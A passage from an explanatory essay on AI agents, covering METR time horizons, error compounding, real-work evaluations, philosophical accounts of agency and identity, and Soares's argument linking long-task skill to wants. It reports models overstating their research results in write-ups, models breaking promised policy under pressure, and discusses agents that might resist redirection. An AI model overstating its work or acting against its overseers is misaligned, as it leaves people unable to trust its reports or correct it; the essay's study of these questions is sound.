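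Training probably explains part of this difference. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can check within minutes whether code passes its tests, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. Tasks with quick, automatic scores are the easiest to train on and to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks made up of them tend to show agents at their best.

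### Doubts about the human times

The time horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it, and these have errors in both directions. Bonuses for speed and the exclusion of failed attempts make tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. But the people METR hires have never seen the project before, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. When METR used problems from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would suggest, and less often than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore compares its agents to a new employee or a freelancer.

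ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without treating the human times as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between experts would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor and their growth rate stays the same.

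An error that changes with the length of the task is more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and true growth would be faster than the published figure. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Estimated times create a similar problem. The human times for 29% of the 228 tasks are experts' estimates rather than measurements, and Faisal reports that those in the new set are mostly estimates. If people tend to overestimate how long a very long job would take, both the working week and the 3.6 months will be too optimistic.

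Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether human time measures difficulty for an AI system. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did.

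Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it to human time, and when they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, they were almost identical to it. The chart may therefore be a good record of improvement at these tasks, even though hours are an uneven unit for measuring it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether human time and difficulty are related in the same way for tasks longer than the existing ones, which took up to 30 hours. METR's latest horizons are in that range.

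### Whether small errors add up

A common argument against long-running agents is that small errors compound. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Then:

$$P(\text{success})=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. At 99.9% reliability, it completes them 90% of the time, and the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the fact that errors compound doesn't mean that long tasks are out of reach.

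The weakest assumption is that one error ruins the task. In the repair of auth.ts, a bad edit would have made the tests fail again, and the agent could have tried another. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, only the rest are fatal:

$$P(\text{success})=\big(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\big)^n$$

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps is again 90%. It makes as many mistakes as before, but most of them only slow it down.

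Agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed runs. For o1, a later reasoning model, this was the main problem in only 2 of 32. The drop fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on multi-step tasks mainly improves recovery. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks.

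Agents don't always repair their mistakes, though. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models that don't reason before they answer made more errors per step once they had already made some, so their errors compound even faster than the simple formula predicts. When the Qwen3 model did reason first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. Prompting a model to reconsider its answers can also make it replace correct ones with wrong ones. Repair depends on whether something in the environment, such as a failed test, shows the agent that it has made a mistake.

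### What the gap between 50% and 80% reveals

If every step carries the same independent risk, then one can predict how the 80% horizon compares with the 50% horizon, whatever the size of the risk:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap varies more in METR's estimates for individual models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5.

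| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew more than fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. (These are METR's estimates at the time, and it has since revised some of them. Kwa and colleagues, for example, give about 110 minutes for o3.) An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would have seen much less progress during 2025 than the growth in the 50% horizon would indicate. From 2019 to early 2025, by contrast, the two horizons doubled at nearly the same rate.

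Part of the stagnation may be an artefact of fitting a logistic curve. All four 80% horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. The curve passes smoothly through this range, so its 80% point depends heavily on results for tasks of other lengths.

A ratio below 0.32 means that the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the horizon curve doesn't establish that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that the risk is constant per minute of human time, but in 2026 he changed to the view that it declines during a task. It may decline because the agent repairs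 its mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate of one per hour in half of all tasks and one per ten hours in the other half, and never repairs them. Its average success is then 80% at about 26 minutes and 50% at about 108 minutes, a ratio of roughly 0.25. The long tasks it completes are mostly of the easier kind, which makes its risk appear to fall with time. METR's data contain large differences of this sort. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same system on the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the simple model predicts about 60%.

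Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk within a task is constant, the chance of succeeding in all four of four separate one-hour runs equals the chance of succeeding in a single four-hour run. This holds for hard and easy tasks alike, and so for their average. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

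But this inference assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by having two open reasoning models carry out a sequence of steps and a sequence twice as long that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. Longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A long task can therefore make a model less accurate from the start, before errors accumulate.

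The compounding-error argument is too simple. Agents repair some errors, other errors make further ones more likely, and the size of the job affects accuracy at every step. The time horizon combines these effects in one number, so it can show that agents have become more successful at long tasks but not why. It also can't establish that agents have the very high reliability some jobs require. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

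### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average score as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length. Agents struggled especially when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. METR has also found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, because code can pass every test and still be too poorly written or documented to use.

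Companies that develop AI have begun to measure this difference on their own work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to compare the two kinds of work. According to Faisal, Naam's horizons for real work at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

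These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in difficulty. Naam inferred the horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities instead of using direct measurements by METR. METR also found that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as employees, which could account for much of the gap if the companies counted their own employees' time and METR counted outsiders' time. That would leave a factor of about 2 to 8 for everything else, including messiness. Even so, a manager who expected an agent to do several hours of an experienced employee's work at a time would often be disappointed.

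The research group Epoch AI tried something close to Karpathy's test, in which a system counts as an agent only if an employer would give it the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Epoch is a single employer, and research and analysis depend heavily on judgement, so the result might be different for a company that mostly needs routine programming. But the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of Karpathy's standard a year after he described it.

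How quickly agents improve at messy work is a separate question from how well they do it at a given time. When Kwa and colleagues split METR's tasks into messier and less messy groups, they found that agents had improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier group. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, and Naam argues that in OpenAI's data the real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest.

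### Agents as AI researchers

AI research combines engineering, which software can often check, with decisions about what to try and whether the results mean anything. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

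Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a method for training AI systems that was as good as a recent human method they hadn't seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

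Besides raising a question of honesty, the overstatements make mistakes harder to correct, because an agent that believes a poor method works well has no reason to look for a better one. A failed test would quickly correct a programmer's mistaken belief, but in research the agent has to design the test itself, and a badly designed experiment can confirm the mistake.

METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In a summary of its pre-release evaluation, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.) An agent could fall well short of full automation and still speed up research a great deal. A study METR published in November suggested, according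 to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### Projects that last for days

Some agents have completed projects that seem far too long for them, judging by their results on ordinary work. Cotra pointed out in March 2026 that agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from the agents' measured horizons. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher.

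The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the agents' task was to write a known argument in a formal language, in enough detail for a program to verify every step. This is an enormous amount of work, because a published proof leaves out many details that readers can fill in for themselves.

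The proof checker makes this kind of project unusually suitable for agents. Suppose an agent gets each step right only half the time, but the checker rejects every wrong attempt and the agent can try each step ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Over 100 steps the agent succeeds with probability:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{100}\approx 0.91$$

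Without the checker, its chance of getting 100 steps right would be practically zero. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a step may fail at it the same way ten times. But the calculation shows why an agent that is fairly unreliable at each step can finish a very long project if something reliable catches its errors.

A checked proof also divides well among many agents. Once a team has settled on the exact statement of an intermediate result, one agent can prove it while others assume it and continue. By METR's reasoning about the thousand mathematics problems, such a project is partly a large number of shorter tasks. But someone also has to choose definitions and intermediate statements that fit together, and a bad choice can force the team to redo a lot of work. The project therefore shows that agents can coordinate a long piece of work, but not that one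 agent could complete an 11-day task alone.

The agents also had some help from a researcher, who directed them. One person overseeing dozens of agents for 11 days can't have checked more than a small part of what they wrote, so the agents must have done most of the detailed work unaided. Such light supervision couldn't have worked in the Epoch or Kirgis experiments, because no program could have identified which results were worth keeping.

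## Whether agency must come from inside the system

One can accept everything about the Fermat project and still deny that any agents took part in it, because a researcher chose the theorem, scaffolds kept the records, and a proof checker caught the errors. On this view, a real agent's goals, identity and learning must arise within it, and a language model that gets them from a prompt and a scaffold is only a very capable tool. None of the definitions that a coding agent meets clearly requires them to arise internally, so better coding performance can't answer the objection.

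### Agentic and agentive systems

Among AI researchers, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) state this view most directly, in *Critique of Agent Model*. Drawing on Descartes, who based agency on independent thought, they distinguish "agentic" from "agentive" systems. An agentic system is competent because of workflows that engineers built around it, while an agentive system's capabilities arise from its own internal organisation. They argue that only an agentive system could act with true autonomy in the open world.

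The paper compares systems on five dimensions and proposes the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) architecture, which would bring all five inside the system. The table compares the proposed architecture with an ordinary coding agent.

| Dimension | Coding agent of late 2026 | GIC architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A user supplies it in the prompt | The system breaks goals down into a hierarchy |
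| Identity | The scaffold inserts instructions and notes | The system has an identity that evolves |
| Decision-making | The model reasons in text and then calls a tool | The system simulates what its actions would lead to, using a separately trained world model |
| Self-regulation | The scaffold sets limits and manages the context, while the model decides when to stop | The system learns to regulate itself, through a part called the configurator |
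| Learning | The parameters stay fixed, and the agent can save notes | The system updates its parameters from real and simulated experience |

A passage that Downes (2026) quotes from the paper explains the last row. The system would change its parameters in response to what happens to it in use. It would also use its world model, the part that predicts the effects of actions, to generate hypothetical sequences of events and train on them.

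The description of agentic systems fits a fixed workflow well but a coding agent rather poorly. In the agent with a 60-line scaffold, for example, most of the competence had to come from the model. Training has also already moved some abilities into the model. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, point out that developers first used prompts to get models to plan and to criticise their own answers, and that reasoning models now often have both abilities built in. Deng, presenting *Critique of Agent Model* on the website Hugging Face, wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". More training seems able to supply decision-making and self-regulation, two of the five dimensions.

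Goals are harder to classify, because "inside" can refer to where a goal is or to where it came from. If developers train a model to be helpful, that aim is inside the model, but people chose it. An agent with a shell can also write itself a new file of instructions, which is outside the model even though the agent produced it. The GIC architecture mostly changes where things are. Engineers would still design the configurator and train the world model, and breaking a goal into subgoals doesn't settle where the main goal comes from.

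Haidemariam argues in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that agentic AI can already represent, evaluate and revise its own goals, which is the opposite of Xing and colleagues' position. This is true of subgoals. An agent repairing auth.ts may decide to find the cause of one failure before looking at the others, and later revise that plan. But in ordinary use the user still sets the final goal, and an agent that revised it would usually count as faulty.

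### Whether there is a lasting agent at all

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, whose title continues "Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents", raise a different problem. Before asking whether something has goals or makes plans, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. They set four conditions for this:

- Identifiability: an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents.
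- Continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment within a session.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent across separate sessions, and small disturbances don't transform it.
- Consistency: its descriptions of itself and its actions don't contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett argue that four features of language models undermine these conditions. The model keeps no state between calls. It samples its output at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Small changes in wording can cause large changes in behaviour. Everything reaches the model as text, including the description of the agent itself, so the agent and its surroundings are both parts of a prompt.

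People who hold that agency must come from inside the system don't think a scaffold of memory and tools can supply it. Saved memories are only more text in the next prompt, and the model may still contradict them. If two apparent agents share one model and have partly overlapping memory stores, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. Tools leave a useful record of what the agent did, but the model may use the same tool differently next time. An agent can also depend on the scaffold for its instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites bug reports about resumed Claude sessions that did not reload custom instructions or a file named IDENTITY.md.

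This is a serious argument against treating the bare model as an agent, but it is weaker against the model and scaffold together, which do keep a state. Foster describes persistence, including the accumulation of context and experience, as one property of an agentic system as a whole. Perrier and Bennett also allow that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices, although it has no body and its staff change. If outside institutions can make a corporation persist, it isn't obvious why access controls, logs and a protected memory store couldn't do the same for an LLM agent. Perrier and Bennett answer that a corporation isn't built on anything as unstable as a language model, so the question is largely how unstable the models are.

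They conjecture that the instability comes with versatility, so a more rigid system would be easier to identify but less capable. Some later evidence suggests otherwise. In the simulated investment fund, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal under pressure, while newer and more capable models hardly did. Random sampling also affects results less than one might expect, since repeated runs of a system on the same task usually had the same outcome in Nguyen and Fithian's data.

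### Measuring identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turned their conditions into scores and added a fifth, recovery, for how far an agent returns to its original state after something disturbs it. To measure identifiability, they start an agent $N$ times from the same prompt and ask it to describe itself:

$$\text{identifiability}=\frac{\max_r n_r}{N}$$

Here $r$ is one of the expected descriptions, and $n_r$ is the number of starts whose answers differ from $r$ by at most a threshold $\delta$. If seven starts out of ten give the right name and role, the score is 0.7. Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps, such as what ID number the agent received at the beginning, that the agent answers correctly.

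The first set of experiments had five tests, each focused on one score. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, scored 1 on continuity and persistence and 0 on identifiability, consistency and recovery. It scored 0 on identifiability in all five tests because it did not reliably state its assigned name and role. It failed on consistency because its answers to factual questions changed when the questions were reworded, and reasoning step by step didn't help.

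These failures did not always lead to worse work. In a second set of experiments, where agents also had to choose tools for each stage of a plan while another model inserted distracting text, they sometimes planned well despite failing on identifiability or recovery. In the persistence test, agents scored perfectly with and without a searchable memory store, but planned better without it. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the scores depend heavily on the threshold $\delta$, as Perrier and Bennett acknowledge. The experiments therefore show more about how to measure identity than about how much of it current agents have.

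The wording of the question also makes a large difference. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) found that agents gave the identifiers of their "direct parent" in all 48 answers to direct questions, but in only 1 of 48 open-ended self-portraits. When a follow-up prompt named the fields to include, the number of answers with the identifiers rose from 0 of 8 to 7 of 8. The agents had the information but didn't volunteer it, just as a person describing themselves might not mention their parents' names.

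*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions of real work with Claude Code and Codex, donated by volunteers. The researchers copied sessions at various points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded it so that the question couldn't affect the original. They compared the answers with those a model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model said it had no preferences after reading filler, but picked Python after a real coding session.

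Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The change often appeared early and didn't grow steadily, and compaction didn't reliably undo it. Inserting one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly every model measured.

Shuffled text from the session, or text from a different session, had a comparable effect, so the particular history didn't cause the change. It would therefore be a mistake to read the change as an agent developing a personality through experience. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in the style of responses and don't assume that the model has a lasting self. But the style changed easily, which supports Perrier and Bennett's point that a model's apparent character depends on the surrounding text.

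### Changing the model and keeping the files

If an agent's identity is in its instructions and memories, that identity should survive a change of model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open-weight models in 5,760 runs. Each agent received the same persona, which described rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure, such as declining a manager's request to skip a verification step. The researchers asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then had it choose an action in a workplace scenario, and finally challenged its choice.

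Every model promised to comply with policy, but their decisions under pressure differed. Switching models sometimes changed behaviour by more than the variation between repeated runs and sometimes made no measurable difference. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance in one model and had a negligible effect in the other two. The same files therefore don't guarantee the same agent, although the experiment covers only a small part of what people mean by identity, because Kang and colleagues measured only compliance and the agents hadn't acquired the memories through their own work.

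This counts against locating the agent in its files, but it supports treating the model and scaffold as one unit, since behaviour depends on both. We wouldn't expect a notebook to preserve its owner's character if someone else inherited it. Perrier and Bennett's follow-up on identity, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), seems to allow for this because, according to Kang and colleagues, it scores the persistence of an agent's behaviour separately from that of its structure.

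More training could make models more consistent, and better scaffolds could protect their memories. Forking is harder to deal with, because when a user splits a run in two, both continue from the same past, and greater consistency can't determine which is the original. This makes it hard to count the agents, but each run can still pursue its goal.

### Living systems and their own norms

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a steadier model would still not be an agent. They belong to a tradition in the philosophy of mind that takes living things as the standard case of agency. A bacterium uses nutrients to rebuild the parts that take them in. Because it makes and maintains itself, some things help it to continue and others don't. This gives it a norm, so no observer has to assign it the goal of finding food.

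Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for autonomous agency. The individuality condition requires a system to be the product of its own activity. A language model isn't, and what it does in use doesn't even change its parameters. The normativity condition requires a system to generate its own norms or goals, which a language model doesn't do either. The interactional asymmetry condition requires a system to be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They think language models partly meet this condition.

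A model in an agent loop does better than a chatbot on interactional asymmetry, since it can keep acting for hours after one request, and a scaffold could easily start it on a schedule. Reinforcement learning also complicates the individuality condition. During training, the model's own attempts determine how its parameters change, so its present form partly results from its past activity. But developers choose the tasks and rewards, and the process stops when they release the model.

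The usual reply on normativity is that human goals have outside causes too. Evolution gave us hunger, parents and teachers shaped our ambitions, and employers give us tasks. If a goal with an outside cause can't be one's own, then nobody has goals of their own. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) shows why some theorists still want an internal starting point. If something outside a system triggers each of its acts, the chain of causes goes back without end, and we never find what initiated the act. The paper therefore requires the system to determine its own goals or norms, and tries to explain how through causation between levels, in which the whole system influences its parts. But requiring an uncaused beginning would exclude people, and it isn't obviously impossible for a whole to influence its parts in software.

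Barandiaran and Almendros could give a better answer. Evolution may have caused hunger, but a person who never eats will die, so food matters to that person wherever the desire came from. Nothing comparable happens to a coding agent that leaves the tests failing. Training could make it more persistent, but wouldn't give it anything to lose. The normativity condition therefore requires an agent to have something at stake, which more training of the present kind can't provide.

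Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce themselves. They say that only living things qualify so far, which doesn't rule out future artificial systems. Software that had to earn money for its servers, and shut down if it failed, might qualify. That depends on how much of itself a system has to produce, since people would still make the hardware.

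It is also doubtful that self-maintenance is what makes something an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the example of a traumatic memory, which preserves itself in the brain despite the person's attempts to suppress it. Few people would call the memory an agent. Conversely, a patient kept alive by machines can still make decisions. Self-maintenance may explain how agency arose in nature without being necessary for it.

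*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) sets a related requirement that doesn't depend on biology, which is that more advanced agents act from an individual history. A single-celled organism regulates itself, but its reaction to light seems to depend on its species, not on anything it has learned. By this standard, a freshly started LLM agent resembles the cell, because every copy of the model has the same dispositions. An agent with months of its own notes would come closer to meeting the standard, provided the notes changed what it did. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this varies from model to model.

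### Notebooks and functionalism

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. They also accept that a model's external memory is sometimes no different from a person's notebook or to-do list. The comparison helps those who argue that LLM agents are real agents, because Shelby is clearly an agent. He forms plans and carries them out, and the plans are his even though his notes are outside his head. People without amnesia rely on calendars, colleagues and institutions in the same way.

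The comparison shows that something can store its memory externally and still be an agent, which considerably weakens the argument from statelessness. But it can't prove that a model with a notebook is an agent, because Shelby also has a body, needs and a character from before his injury.

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that functionalists can comfortably count language models as agents. Functionalism defines mental states by how they arise from inputs, lead to other states and produce outputs, regardless of whether this happens in neurons or software. The disagreement over LLM agents is therefore partly an old disagreement about whether minds depend on life, which benchmarks won't resolve.

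### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems built on transformers, the design behind most language models, can't be morally responsible for what they do. Keshet holds that responsibility requires free will, in the sense of being an agent that makes commitments. Such an agent needs states that have meaning for the agent itself, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that transformers lack both.

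Keshet puts the output of language models in the same category as a thermometer's reading of 22°C, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken.

The title refers to how models select tokens. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

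$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model is choosing between only two tokens. One begins a call to run the tests and has a score of 2, and the other begins an edit and has a score of 1. At $T=1$, the model runs the tests 73% of the time. At $T=0.5$, it runs them 88% of the time, and as $T$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%. Keshet says such randomness makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author.

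That is right, but it doesn't show that the model isn't choosing. If an LLM agent responds to reasons, it does so through the scores. A new error message in the prompt can change the scores so that editing becomes the better option, with or without a random draw. Switching off the randomness wouldn't change Keshet's conclusion either, because the argument rests on the claim about intrinsic intentionality.

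Keshet supports that claim partly by describing training as learning to predict human text, without the model ever sampling its own output. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers use for agents, which trains a model on its own complete attempts at a task. That training connects what a coding agent writes about a test to what happens when the test runs. Keshet could answer that test results are also just tokens to the model. He makes a similar point about models that process images, whose answers often reflect text patterns more than the picture.

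Keshet also considers the functionalist reply and rejects it, because having the right functional organisation doesn't establish that a system's states mean anything to it. He allows that a physical process might produce intrinsic intentionality, so he doesn't exclude machines by definition. But if neither behaviour nor functional organisation is sufficient evidence of intrinsic intentionality, it is very difficult to test for, and it is hard to see what result of further training could persuade him.

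The part about commitment is easier to investigate. Keshet notes that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another. The same weakness appeared when models promised Kang and colleagues that they would follow policy, then violated it under pressure. Violation rates differed between models, so training probably affects them. People also break their word, but others can hold them to it afterwards, which depends on social arrangements as much as on what is inside the person.

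Keshet's conclusion that responsibility stays with developers and users also doesn't imply that LLM agents aren't agents, because something can be an agent without being morally responsible. A dog that digs under a fence to escape, for example, pursues a goal and adapts its methods, but people don't hold it morally responsible.

### Less demanding accounts

The philosophers Leonard Dung, Patrick Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend less demanding accounts of agency, which don't require a system to be alive or to have chosen its ultimate goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) doesn't require humanlike mental states either. A robot can cross a room and do complex, goal-directed things there without beliefs about the room that resemble ours.

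*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) attributes functional agency to a system that generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat generates actions but has no model of outcomes, because its designer worked out the physics in advance. An LLM agent meets all three conditions to some degree. It runs a test because it expects to learn something from the output, and when a fix fails, it tries another. Its performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games is clearer evidence, because it had to discover what its actions did.

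*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) cites Dung for the view that agency involves goal-directedness, and objects that accounts based on behaviour are circular. If we infer agency from behaviour alone, behaviour becomes the definition of agency, and systems with entirely different mechanisms count as the same. For example, the program that got a perfect score in the ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded moves would count the same as a system that worked out those moves itself.

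But behavioural tests can distinguish some mechanisms if the tester varies the conditions, and researchers can examine a system's internals, as they did with probes in the grid experiment. Neither method will detect intrinsic intentionality, though both provide evidence about whether the system represents outcomes and adapts to them, which is all that functional agency requires.

### Learning after release

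Of the requirements for internal agency, learning during deployment is most clearly an engineering problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a standard agent adapts by updating a temporary state, such as the examples in its context, so its underlying capabilities stay within the limits of its initial setup. To exceed those limits, it would have to change its scaffold or parameters.

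Agents can already make lasting changes to parts of the scaffold. Voyager saved skills, and Frieder's small agent kept files of confirmed rules. This is learning in the ordinary sense, since the agents could do things at the end that they couldn't do at the beginning.

But the value of such records depends on the model that reads them. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray that moved agents' memories to an upgraded model. Memories in a fixed format transferred reliably. Moving compressed notes in ordinary language changed accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, up or down depending on the direction of the move. Experienced human workers don't usually have to reread a description of their skills to use them. Xing and colleagues want to remove this difference by having the system update its parameters.

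Commercial LLM agents don't yet update their parameters as they work. Developers can train a later model on records of earlier runs, but then people decide what it learns and when. Sutton's agents that learn continuously from their own experience are still plans, and so is the GIC architecture. Nothing in principle seems to prevent such systems, and an agent whose parameters changed with its experience would address much of Karpathy's complaint and meet the demand for an individual history.

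Letting an agent update its own parameters would also make the identity problem worse. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially from one version to the next. An agent that updated its parameters every day could change as much without anyone releasing a new version, and last month's test results might no longer apply to it. Perrier and Bennett accept that an agent has to change, so this wouldn't disqualify it from being one. But its developers would have to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning, especially since Xing and colleagues want agentive systems to remain under human oversight.

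## Whether skill at long tasks brings wants of its own

AI safety researchers care where an agent's goals come from because this affects whether people can redirect it. If an agent pursues only what its user asks for, the user can redirect it by asking for something else. An agent with other goals might work against anyone who tried to redirect it. By 2023, language models could answer questions and write code without seeming to want anything, and critics asked when the people who had warned of goal-driven agents would change their minds.

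Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for such warnings, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023). He pointed out that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with foreshadowing, and argued that this was nearly the same fact as their lack of wants. On this view, the systems of 2023 were not a test of the warnings.

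### The argument in steps

Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition covers only behavior, not feelings or anything else inside the system. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

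With that definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that changes its target whenever it meets an obstacle will rarely reach the target it started with.
3. A system that reliably succeeds at long tasks must therefore keep returning to the same target and finding new ways to reach it.
4. Doing that is what it means to want something in the behaviourist sense.
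5. Systems that succeed at long tasks will therefore want things in this sense, and systems that want nothing will fail at them.
6. The language models of 2023 did badly at long tasks, so their apparent lack of wants is what the theory predicts.
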